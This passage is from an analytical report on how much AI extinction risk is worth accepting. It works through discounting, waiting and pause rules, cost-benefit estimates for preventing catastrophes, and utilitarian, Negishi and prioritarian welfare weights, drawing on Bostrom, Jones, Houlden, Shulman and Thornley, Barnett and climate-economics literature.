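As at the higher rate, most of the threshold comes from a ratio of discount rates. The lower death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. This makes a constant stream of welfare eleven times as valuable, which justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or about 91%.

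Each person gains far less than this, since life expectancy only doubles, from 100 years to 200. The rest of the increase comes from the faster population growth in Jones's model. After 500 years, the world with AI has about 12 times as many people as the world without it, and after 1,000 years about 150 times as many. A patient planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 91% chance of human extinction in return for a 9% chance of this much larger population.

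When Jones holds the number of births each year fixed, he gets a threshold of 50%, and he concludes that faster population growth isn't important to his argument. That is fair if the argument is only that longer lives can justify large risks, but population growth makes a big difference to how large a risk they can justify. Even the 50% depends on a bigger population, since doubling lifespans with the same number of births doubles the number of people alive at any time.

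Suppose the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, so that births fell by half when lifespans doubled. The same number of people would be alive each year, each as well off as before. A planner who added up welfare year by year would see no gain, and so would accept no AI risk for the sake of longer life alone. People alive today would disagree, because they would get the extra years, at the expense of people who were never born.

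Houlden describes another version of Jones's model, in which the planner can discount future generations at a different rate from the one individuals apply to their own lives. If individuals use 1% a year and AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, each lifetime is worth 67 discounted years instead of 50. If as many people are born either way, the threshold depends only on the ratio of those two values and is about 25%. In this version, caring equally about future generations doesn't push the threshold towards 91%.

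### Counting future people when nations don't

A planner who counts future people may well prefer less risk than governments that neglect them. In the report's first example, welfare was 100 without AI and 110 with it, which gave a threshold of 9.1%. Suppose future generations would have another 1,000 units of welfare whether or not AI arrives now. Success then raises the total from 1,100 to 1,110, and the threshold falls to 0.9%.

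The difference comes from counting future generations rather than foreigners. An American government that counted future Americans but no foreigners would lower its threshold by just as much, if America's future were as large relative to its present as the world's is. Counting foreigners matters only to the extent that future births are spread unevenly across countries, which gives the thresholds of countries with more births more weight in the planner's average.

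The effect is stronger for decisions about how fast to develop AI. In the earlier calculation, people in the developer country would accept an extra 0.47% risk to get AI a year sooner. Later generations gain almost nothing from that year but would lose everything if humanity went extinct. If their welfare is worth ten times that of the people alive now, the acceptable extra risk falls to about 0.04%.

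Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. If AI would raise their welfare by 10% too, from 1,000 to 1,100, the threshold stays at 9.1%. The threshold could even rise if successful AI made humanity safer from other dangers. Houlden notes that a 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes works like a 1% discount rate, because in either case next year's welfare counts for 1% less. If that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years. If AI halved it permanently, humanity could expect 2,000 years, and a planner who didn't discount would accept a 50% risk from AI for that gain alone. Bostrom expects superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. But the calculation assumes that the reduction would be permanent and that people couldn't reduce those dangers in some other way, and both are very strong assumptions.

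### What present people's interests already justify

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They count any event that kills at least five billion people as a catastrophe, including many that some people would survive.

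Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a package of prevention that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. The paper assumes that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of this,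 or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone exceed the package's cost.

The inputs are mostly cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point reduction in risk more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The weakest input is the risk reduction, which rests on their judgement and not on direct evidence. If the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points, it would fail the strictest version of the test, which counts only living Americans.

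Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics. They allow at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious figures for the value of life and the discount rate, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, which makes their case for AI safety work stronger than their case for the whole package.

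National borders matter when prevention gets more expensive. A $1 trillion measure that achieved the same 0.1-point reduction would cost the United States more than the $646 billion it would gain, but a coalition of countries could share the cost so that each gained more than it paid.

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base policy on the huge number of people who might live in the future, because doing so would demand too much of people today. If failing to create those future people would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice now would be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and it would soon be voted out. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding the most effective measures.

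A person can believe that future people count equally and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of people alive today, so this belief does not always imply excessive sacrifices. A finance ministry needs a specific limit, which is harder to determine. Shulman and Thornley would base it on how much citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American gave $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on refuges whose occupants might rebuild civilisation.

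Their result is about paying to lower a risk, which, unlike slowing AI down, doesn't require giving up any of AI's benefits. They acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people now alive of better medicines and longer lives, but they don't estimate how much caution those people's interests would justify.

### Barnett's case against relying on the far future

Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be so bad that delaying AI is worth almost any sacrifice. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) first objects that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, and few people would support a ruinous war because of its calculated benefits in the very distant future.

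Barnett's more unusual argument concerns Bostrom's older essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued that humanity might spread through space and eventually number far more than 10²³ people, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than saving billions of lives through faster progress. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would leave the Earth lifeless. But he says AI systems that killed everyone would probably survive and build their own civilisation. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive now, but intelligent life from Earth could still have a vast future.

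On this view, AI mainly endangers people alive today, and we should weigh that danger against what faster AI could do for them. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He estimates that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. That estimate looks high, because Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 620 million over a decade, and AI would not have prevented all of them.

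Several readers doubted that AI systems would replace humans after an extinction, or that a replacement would preserve much of value. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a bioweapon that killed everyone before AI systems could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail, and no civilisation would follow. Dylan Richardson doubted that AI minds would be much like ours, and suggested they might have only brief flashes of experience. Barnett had already rejected the idea that only biological minds can have moral value. But a planner who cares specifically about human descendants loses all of them in a replacement, however happy the AI systems are.

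David Denkenberger replied that a future run by AI is extremely unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by humans, and that the future is so large that a difference of less than one part in a billion would outweigh the lives of everyone alive today. Barnett answered that this assumes preventing an AI takeover now would secure human control forever. If humans would eventually lose control anyway, prevention would only delay this for a very short time by astronomical standards.

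Denkenberger agreed that humanity will probably lose control in the end, but argued that even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it is enough. The arithmetic supports him, since one billionth of 10²³ lives is 10¹⁴, more than 10,000 times the present population. But Shulman and Thornley say this kind of calculation goes too far. If a one-in-a-billion chance can decide the matter, it could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Nobody can estimate such a chance well enough to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion.

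Charlie Guthmann thought Barnett was selective about uncertainty, dismissing predictions of long-run harm while treating AI's medical benefits as nearly guaranteed. Guthmann recalled that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval after they are invented, and argued that much ill health comes from habits such as smoking, which better science won't necessarily change. Forecasts over decades are still easier than forecasts over billions of years, so Barnett can reasonably give them more weight. But most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example are further away than Barnett thinks people can usefully predict, so to be consistent he would have to discount those as well.

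## Waiting for safer AI and who bears the delay

Someone who would accept a 20% risk of catastrophe might still do better to wait until the risk falls to 10%. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime, and successful AI might have saved many of them. The best time to launch depends on how fast the risk falls and how fast people die.

### The waiting rule

Suppose successful AI would let people live for many centuries. What matters most to someone alive today is then the chance of living until the launch and surviving it. Let P be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and m the share of people who die each year. Another year of waiting lowers P, but a fraction m of the people who could have benefited will die first. They lose out only if the launch would have succeeded, so it is best to wait as long as:

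yearly fall in P > m × (1 − P)

The rule ignores discounting, the years people live while they wait, and the small death rate after success.

If a 20% risk shrinks by a tenth each year, it falls by 2 percentage points in the first year. If 2.5% of people die each year, deaths during that year offset the reduction by 2.5% × 0.8, or 2 points, so waiting gains almost nothing. By a more exact calculation, the best wait is just under five months. With a death rate of 1%, deaths offset only 0.8 points in the first year, and the best wait is about eight years, when the risk is about 9%.

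### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom uses a fuller version of this rule, which includes the years people live before the launch and the death rate after it. He sets the death rate before the launch at 2.5% a year. The table gives some of his results.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | None | None |
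| 20% | a hundredth | None | None |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | a hundredth | None | 29 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | half | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | a hundredth | 14 years | 76 years |

Most of the waits are short. If safety work goes very fast, the risk soon becomes small, so there is little reason to wait longer. Waiting also makes little sense if the work goes very slowly, unless the risk is very high, because it reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. Discounting lengthens some of the waits because most of the extra life is far in the future.

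Launching AI at the best time can still be very dangerous. In one version of the model, life after AI is twice as good and each extra year is worth a little less than the last. If the chance that everyone dies starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when that chance is still 21%.

The short waits depend on the assumption that success would let people live another 1,400 years. If it extended their remaining years only from 40 to 60, the optimal wait under Bostrom's formula in the 20% case would rise from eight months to about 11 years.

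These results also depend on ignoring future generations. A reader of Bostrom's post recreated the model and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the 20% case, they would wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

### How fast people die

Bostrom's 2.5% yearly death rate is much too high for the next few years. He treats the risk of death as constant, but it is low when people are young and rises as they age. By his own figure, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population.

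A more realistic death rate, with the same average of 40 remaining years, would start at 0.75% and rise by about 3.7% a year as people age. With that rate, the best wait in the 20% case would be a little over eight years, compared with Bostrom's eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 8%.

The same correction applies to the earlier calculations for treatments that reach other countries late. With the rising rate, about 20% of people die during a 20-year wait, instead of 39%.

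The correction makes less difference if AI would also make life much better straight away, because even those who survive the wait then lose something by waiting. If life is twice as good after success and the discount rate is 3%, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch immediately in the 20% case. With the more realistic death rates, the best choice is to wait about two years.

### Pausing once the system exists

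Researchers may learn more about making a system safe once they can study the system itself. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building and deploying it. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, and then more slowly.

If AGI were available now with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, long enough to cut the risk to about 10%. At a 5% risk it would be 3.6 months, and at 1% there would be no pause. These lengths largely reflect the assumed schedule, in which safety progress slows at exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years. Nobody has measured how quickly safety work would go at that stage.

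In the same model, it is often best to reach AGI sooner and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20% now, and safety work would lower it by 5% a year until then. If people could instead build AGI immediately, the best choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

This advice is dangerous if the pause never happens. After rushing to build AGI, the world would face the full 20% risk, whereas five more years of ordinary safety work would have cut it to about 15%. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, but he admits that competition limits how long it can do this. He puts current leads at a few months.

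Tests could help people decide how long to pause. Bostrom models a series of rough safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers can launch once the results are good enough, and the average risk rises slightly. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

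### When a pause does harm

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide might require oppressive surveillance.

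One reader objects that many of these arguments against pausing describe pauses that fail, whereas a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and would last until there was agreement on safety. This is a fair reply to the claim that pausing is a bad idea in principle. But governments can only attempt a successful pause, and the chance that it fails counts against trying.

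Bostrom considers the possibility that medicine could lengthen life without superintelligence. If people became confident that it would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, they could wait 50 years for AGI at a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait carries today. Another objection is that he neglects this possibility, and the reader who raised it wants to know how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom gives no probability, though the probability could change his results more than many of the details he models carefully.

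In reply, Bostrom says progress on ageing has been slow, and AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause late. It is also a reason to use existing AI for medical research during a pause, which would make the pause less harmful.

### Pausing when AI brings only growth

Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* adds a pause to Jones's growth model. AI does not lengthen lives in this version, so the only loss from a pause is delayed growth. AI raises annual growth from 2% to 30% but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which a six-month pause lowers to either 0.95% or 0.9%.

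The pause improves welfare only when utility curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. It raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case, but lowers welfare in other cases, sometimes by around 0.4%.

The more cautious planners, with higher curvature, gain less from a pause because they would run the AI for less time. Under Jones's simple rule, a planner with γ = 1 would run it for 80 years, so a small cut in the yearly risk adds up, whereas a planner with γ = 2 would stop after about five years and has much less risk to remove.

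Houlden also looks for the best length of pause when the risk shrinks by about 10% or 20% for every year of waiting. The original results favored a long pause in a few cases, including one of 13 years, and no pause in the rest. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because the code had compared each pause length only with similar ones, so it could miss a much longer pause that was better. The new code finds that pausing is best in some cases where the original table showed no pause. So even if a short pause would lower welfare, a longer one could still raise it.

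### Which countries lose most by waiting

Population size cancels out of both the waiting rule and the risk threshold. So if people in the developer country died at the same rate as people elsewhere, and everyone got the treatments at the same time, the country and the global planner would choose the same wait.

Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average, even though they are younger. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in average remaining years among everyone alive is much smaller. He gives no country figures for remaining life.

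Even if he is right, people in poor countries may not lose more from a short delay. Remaining life matters for a choice between AI and no AI, but the yearly death rate matters for a short wait. If everyone in a town is 25 and will die at 60, they each have 35 years left, and none of them die during a five-year delay. In a second town, where ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80, people have 40 years left on average, but about 6% of them die during the same delay.

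Countries with young populations can have low death rates even when they are fairly poor. A smaller share of people die each year in India than in Japan, although Japanese people live much longer. The United States also has a higher death rate than the world as a whole, with about three million deaths a year, or 0.9% of the population, compared with 0.76% worldwide.

The next table uses the waiting rule to show how far one year of safety work must lower a 20% risk to justify the wait. As before, 4% of the world's people live in the developer country.

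| People elsewhere whose treatments would come a year later | Fall in risk that justifies the wait for the developer | Fall in risk that justifies it for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Half | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| None | 0.7 points | 0.03 points |

The planner is more willing to wait in every row. In the lower rows, many people elsewhere would not get the treatments any sooner if AI arrived a year earlier, but they would still benefit from the lower risk that comes with waiting.

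This supports the view that developer countries accept too much risk, but the difference in the first row is small. The earlier calculation for income gains produced a difference of about the same size in the other direction when everyone benefited a year sooner. The conclusion therefore depends largely on how many people elsewhere would benefit sooner.

Among poor countries, a delay in new treatments might lead to more deaths in Chad and Nigeria, where many people die young, than in India. But better healthcare using existing medicine could prevent a large share of those early deaths during a pause, particularly among small children.

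How much people lose by waiting varies much more within countries than between them. If the risk is 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, anyone whose yearly chance of dying is above about 2.6% would do best with an immediate launch. This includes many people in their eighties and many who are seriously ill. Healthy people in their early twenties lose very little by waiting. Rich countries tend to have older populations, so their average citizen can have more to lose from a delay.

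### An extra year or two

The waiting rule can be applied to the extra year or two that Shulman thinks AI leaders would take if they had no rivals. If AI could have saved everyone who would die during the wait at the world's present death rate, the wait would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by at least these amounts:

| Risk if launched now | Fall needed for a one-year wait | Fall needed for a two-year wait |
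|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 points | Not possible |
| 5% | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

For people who care only about their own chance of a very long life, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how risky AI is. If the risk is 20%, a two-year delay would have to remove only about a sixteenth of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 1%, a one-year delay would have to remove about three quarters of it, and a two-year delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. People who disagree about whether to delay may therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

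The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law is much shorter, at 60 to 90 days. If it delayed the final launch by 90 days, it would have to lower a 20% risk by only about 0.15 percentage points to justify the delay. Several successive waits would need a larger total reduction. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety while it lasts.

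## How a global planner weighs rich and poor

Waiting a year for AI could harm a sick farmer in Chad far more than a healthy student in Boston. A global planner has to decide how much weight to give each person's gains and losses. In the examples so far, the planner has weighted everyone's welfare equally. Economists sometimes use other weights, and some of these would change how much AI risk the planner accepts.

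### Three kinds of weights

Suppose each group contains n people, each with a welfare of u. A planner with utilitarian weights maximises:

Sum of n × u over all groups

A planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally would rather give an extra dollar to a poor person than to a rich one, because the dollar does more for the poor person.

Prioritarian weights favour people who are worse off even when everyone would gain the same amount of welfare. The planner maximises:

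Sum of n × φ(u) over all groups

Here φ (phi) is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root. With a square root, raising one person's welfare from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the total, while raising another's from 6 to 7 adds 0.20. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred dollars might help that person as much as a poor person, but a prioritarian would still prefer to give it to the poor person.

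Negishi weights work in the other direction. The planner maximises:

Sum of n × u / u′(c) over all groups

An extra dollar adds less welfare for rich people, so u′(c) is smaller for them and dividing by it gives them more weight. A dollar then adds the same amount to the total no matter who receives it. With logarithmic utility, a person's weight equals their consumption, so someone who consumes a fifth as much as an American gets a fifth of the weight. (The calculations here fix the weights at incomes before AI.)

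### How Negishi weights entered climate economics

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi used these weights to prove that competitive markets produce the same outcome as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, if the weights are chosen correctly. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how to find them. The modeller guesses some weights, checks whether each person would spend more or less than they have, and adjusts the weights until everyone stays within their budget. This procedure takes the existing distribution of wealth as given.

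William Nordhaus and Zili Yang brought Negishi weights into climate economics in 1996 with RICE, a model that divides the world into regions. With utilitarian weights, the optimal policy in a regional model includes sending money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, whatever the carbon policy. Stanton quotes one group of modellers who worried that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Negishi weights avoid this result because moving a dollar between regions no longer raises total weighted welfare. They also lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

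Stanton objects that the weights make human welfare count for more in rich regions, and that few people who use the models' results know this. She also finds the method inconsistent, because the models treat a dollar as worth more to people today than to future generations, who are assumed to be richer, but do not apply the same reasoning when comparing a poor region with a rich one.

Nordhaus has defended Negishi weights as a way of calculating what markets would do, without claiming that the result is fair. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) accepts this use as coherent but separates how much each person's welfare matters from whether large transfers between countries are politically possible, two questions that the weights combine. A modeller can rule out transfers and still give everyone's welfare equal weight.

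A planner who decides only how much AI risk to accept can't redistribute money, so the problem that led climate modellers to adopt Negishi weights doesn't arise. The weights might still be useful as a rough measure of what people would pay. If the Negishi-weighted total rises, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. Stanton cites Amartya Sen's objection to such compensation tests, which is that they are unnecessary if the winners do pay, and if the winners don't, it is unclear why the losers should regard the change as an improvement. With a risk of extinction, the winners would also have to pay in advance, since nobody would be left to collect the money afterwards.

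The choice of weights matters for climate policy. In *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2009) found that giving more weight to losses in poorer places substantially raised estimates of the harm from carbon emissions. In some cases it turned an estimated benefit into a harm, or the reverse.

But equal weights don't always favour stricter policy. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* works through a simple case with a rich North and a poorer, more populous South. If warming does twice as much damage relative to income in the South as in the North, the best uniform carbon price is 16% higher with utilitarian weights than with Negishi weights. If it does half as much, the price is 17% lower. The utilitarian price is higher only when the South would want a higher price than the North.

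Prioritarian weights came into this literature later. *Priority for the worse off and the social cost of carbon*, by Matthew Adler and co-authors, uses RICE to compare a utilitarian planner who discounts the future with a prioritarian planner who doesn't. The social cost of carbon is the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide, expressed as an equally bad loss of consumption today. The two planners differ in both weights and discounting, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of priority for the worse off.

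### Two groups

In the earlier example with a developer country and everyone else, Negishi weights change the size of the gap but not its direction.

| Diffusion share | Developer's threshold | Planner's threshold, utilitarian weights | Planner's threshold, Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| 0.73 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
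| 1 | 18.8% | 23.7% | 22.9% |

The developer's people are 4% of the population but have 17% of the Negishi weight, which moves the planner's threshold closer to theirs. The planner's threshold can't go past theirs, because it is an average of the two groups' thresholds.

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* proves a similar result for carbon. With two regions, the utilitarian and Negishi prices both lie between the prices that the North and the South would each choose for the whole world. Under some further assumptions, the Negishi price is the "one dollar, one vote" average of those two choices, and the utilitarian price is close to the "one person, one vote" average.

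The dispute over Negishi weights therefore matters little when the world is divided into a developer country and everyone else. If people elsewhere would accept more risk than the developer, the planner would too, under either set of weights.

### Three groups

The world outside the developer country is very unequal, and AI may benefit some people there much more than others. Suppose a middle group gets the full benefit of AI and a very poor group gets none. As before, u = 6 + ln c, and successful AI multiplies consumption by four for those who benefit. Each group's influence is the share of the planner's average that comes from its threshold.

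| Group | Share of people | Consumption | Own threshold | Influence, utilitarian weights | Influence, Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4% | 1 | 18.8% | 6.0% | 21.2% |
| Middle | 56% | 0.3 | 22.4% | 69.8% | 74.5% |
| Poorest | 40% | 0.05 | 0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |

The planner's threshold is 16.8% with utilitarian weights and 20.7% with Negishi weights, so the developer accepts too much risk under the first and is too cautious under the second. Each person's welfare, prospects and chance of dying are the same in both calculations.

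The direction can change because the developer's threshold now lies between the other two groups' thresholds. The middle group would accept more risk than the developer, while the poorest would accept none, since a catastrophe would kill them and success would bring them nothing. Negishi weights give the poorest group almost no influence on the result, even though it makes up 40% of humanity, because its members consume so little.

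Combining the two poorer groups would hide this disagreement. On average, their people consume about 0.2 and have a diffusion share of 0.58. If we assign these averages to everyone in both groups, the planner's threshold is 15.8% with utilitarian weights and 16.4% with Negishi weights, so the developer accepts too much risk either way. Anthoff and colleagues similarly found that adding up climate damage country by country instead of region by region could more than double their estimates of the harm from carbon, depending on how unequal incomes are within regions.

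The example is deliberately extreme, because few people would get nothing from AI that quadrupled everyone else's income. If the poorest group's diffusion share rose above about 0.22, the utilitarian planner would also accept more risk than the developer. The result therefore depends on AI largely bypassing the poorest people, not just benefiting them less than others.

If it does bypass them, utilitarian weights are easier to defend. The main practical argument for Negishi weights is that they prevent transfers, and this planner can't make any.

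Using a foreign welfare weight in national policy creates a separate problem. Anthoff and Tol (2007) point out in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* that standard equity weights can lead a government to value harm to its own citizens differently than it does in its other policies. They propose four alternatives, including one based on sovereignty and one based on altruism. In climate economics, changing the reference region can also change an estimate a hundredfold, according to Anthoff and colleagues. A risk threshold doesn't depend on the reference region because it is a ratio, so multiplying every weight by the same number leaves it unchanged.

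### Bostrom's argument that priority favours speed

Bostrom argues that a planner who gives priority to the worse off should want superintelligence sooner than a utilitarian would. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success. People who are old or sick also have less chance of surviving until a safer launch.

The waiting rule supports the argument about sick people. At a 20% risk, a one-year delay had to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the planner gives double weight to the people who would die during that year, the figure rises to about 1.2 points, assuming an earlier launch would have saved all of them. People whom the treatments wouldn't reach in time gain nothing from an earlier launch, however much weight the planner gives them.

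Income raises the same issue. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper. One way to give priority to the worse off is to take the square root of each person's expected welfare. If everyone in the three-group example got the full benefit, this priority would raise the planner's threshold only slightly, from 25.1% to 25.6%. If the poorest group got nothing, it would lower the threshold from 16.8% to 15.5%. Priority therefore raises the threshold, as Bostrom says, when the worse off share fully in the benefits, but lowers it when they mostly share the danger.

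The effect of priority also depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of taking age into account:

- People with fewer years left are worse off. This gives old people more weight and favours speed.
- People who have lived fewer years so far are worse off. This gives young people more weight and favours waiting.
- People whose whole lives will be shorter are worse off. In rich countries, Bostrom thinks this would probably favour speed, because people around 80 can expect the shortest total lives. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will.
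- Dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. Bostrom compares a life on this view to a cup that is eventually full.

Bostrom rejects judging people's claims only by the years they have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of treatment would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger. Counting whole lives makes their claims equal, which Bostrom finds more plausible. But he isn't sure which way counting whole lives would push the planner when it comes to poor countries, because high infant mortality there gives newborns short expected lives.

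The "full cup" view would favour a much later launch. Very long lives are less valuable on this view, so there is less to gain from success. It also gives more weight to the young, who haven't filled their cups and have the most to lose if the launch goes wrong.

Bostrom's average person is about 30 and has 40 years left, so they would reach 70 without AI. If years after 70 counted for nothing and AI offered only longer life, that person would have no reason to accept any risk. If AI also made life twice as good, the highest risk worth accepting would be 50%. If years after 70 counted too, it would be about 99%.

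Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with the pain, illness and loneliness that often come with it. A superintelligence that restored people's health would remove much of the reason to think 70 years are enough. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

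This is a good answer to the claim that later years have little value, but not to someone who agrees that an 80-year-old's life is valuable and still thinks a child has a stronger claim to reach 80. Bostrom distinguishes the full cup from this "fair innings" view, on which a person who dies young misses out on a fair share of life. A planner who held the fair innings view could want everyone to live for centuries and still be especially reluctant to risk children's lives.

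### Expected welfare or actual outcomes

A prioritarian planner must also decide when to apply the extra weight. Under ex ante prioritarianism, the planner calculates each person's expected welfare, including the chance of catastrophe, and then gives priority to people with poor prospects. Under ex post prioritarianism, the planner applies φ to how well each person's life goes in each possible future, and then averages over the futures.

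For AI risk, the choice between them matters far more than the choice between prioritarian and utilitarian weights. The table uses a square root for φ and a welfare of zero for people killed in a catastrophe.

| Rule | Developer | Planner, two groups, full benefits for all | Planner, three groups, no benefits for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 18.8% | 23.7% | 16.8% |
| Priority by expected welfare | 18.8% | 23.8% | 15.5% |
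| Priority by actual outcomes | 9.9% | 12.7% | 8.1% |

Priority by actual outcomes roughly halves every threshold. People are as badly off as possible in a future where everyone has died, so the planner gives great weight to avoiding it. The gains from success count for less because they go to people who are already alive and doing fairly well. This makes the planner cautious about the deaths of both rich and poor people.

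In the two-group case, a government that used the planner's rule would accept a risk of only 9.9%, less than the planner's 12.7%. Comparing the planner's 12.7% with a utilitarian government's 18.8% would wrongly suggest that the nation is reckless towards foreigners.

The caution also depends on ignoring the years people have already lived. If the planner takes the square root of each person's welfare over a whole life, an adult who dies in a catastrophe no longer counts as having zero welfare. For someone in the developer country who has lived 40 years at a welfare of 6 a year and has 40 more to come, the threshold is then 16.1%, much closer to the utilitarian 18.8% than to 9.9%. A newborn's threshold would still be 9.9%.

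The strongest objection to judging by actual outcomes is that the planner may refuse something everyone wants. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% in the two-group case with full benefits. People in the developer country would accept up to 18.8% and people elsewhere up to 24%, so AI raises everyone's expected welfare. A planner who gives priority based on actual outcomes still refuses it. This violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should choose an option that everyone prefers.

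Judging by expected welfare respects that principle but has problems of its own. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, explain them with a coin toss that decides whether two people live or die. Each person's welfare is 1 if they live and 0 if they die. The table shows how different rules score three versions of the toss, again with a square root for φ.

| What the coin decides | Utilitarian | Priority by expected welfare | Priority by actual outcomes | Fleurbaey's rule |
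|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both live or both die | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which of the two dies | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Nothing, since the same person always dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Priority by expected welfare is the only rule here that ranks a fair lottery above choosing the victim beforehand, and many people would agree with that ranking. But it ranks a lottery in which two people live or die together the same as a lottery that is certain to leave one alive and the other dead. Someone who cares about how unequal people's lives turn out will probably find this unsatisfactory.

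The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule that does respond to that inequality. For each possible future, the planner finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, then averages those levels over the futures. The rule favours a shared fate because a shared fate leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the rule does not account for whether people had a fair chance beforehand.

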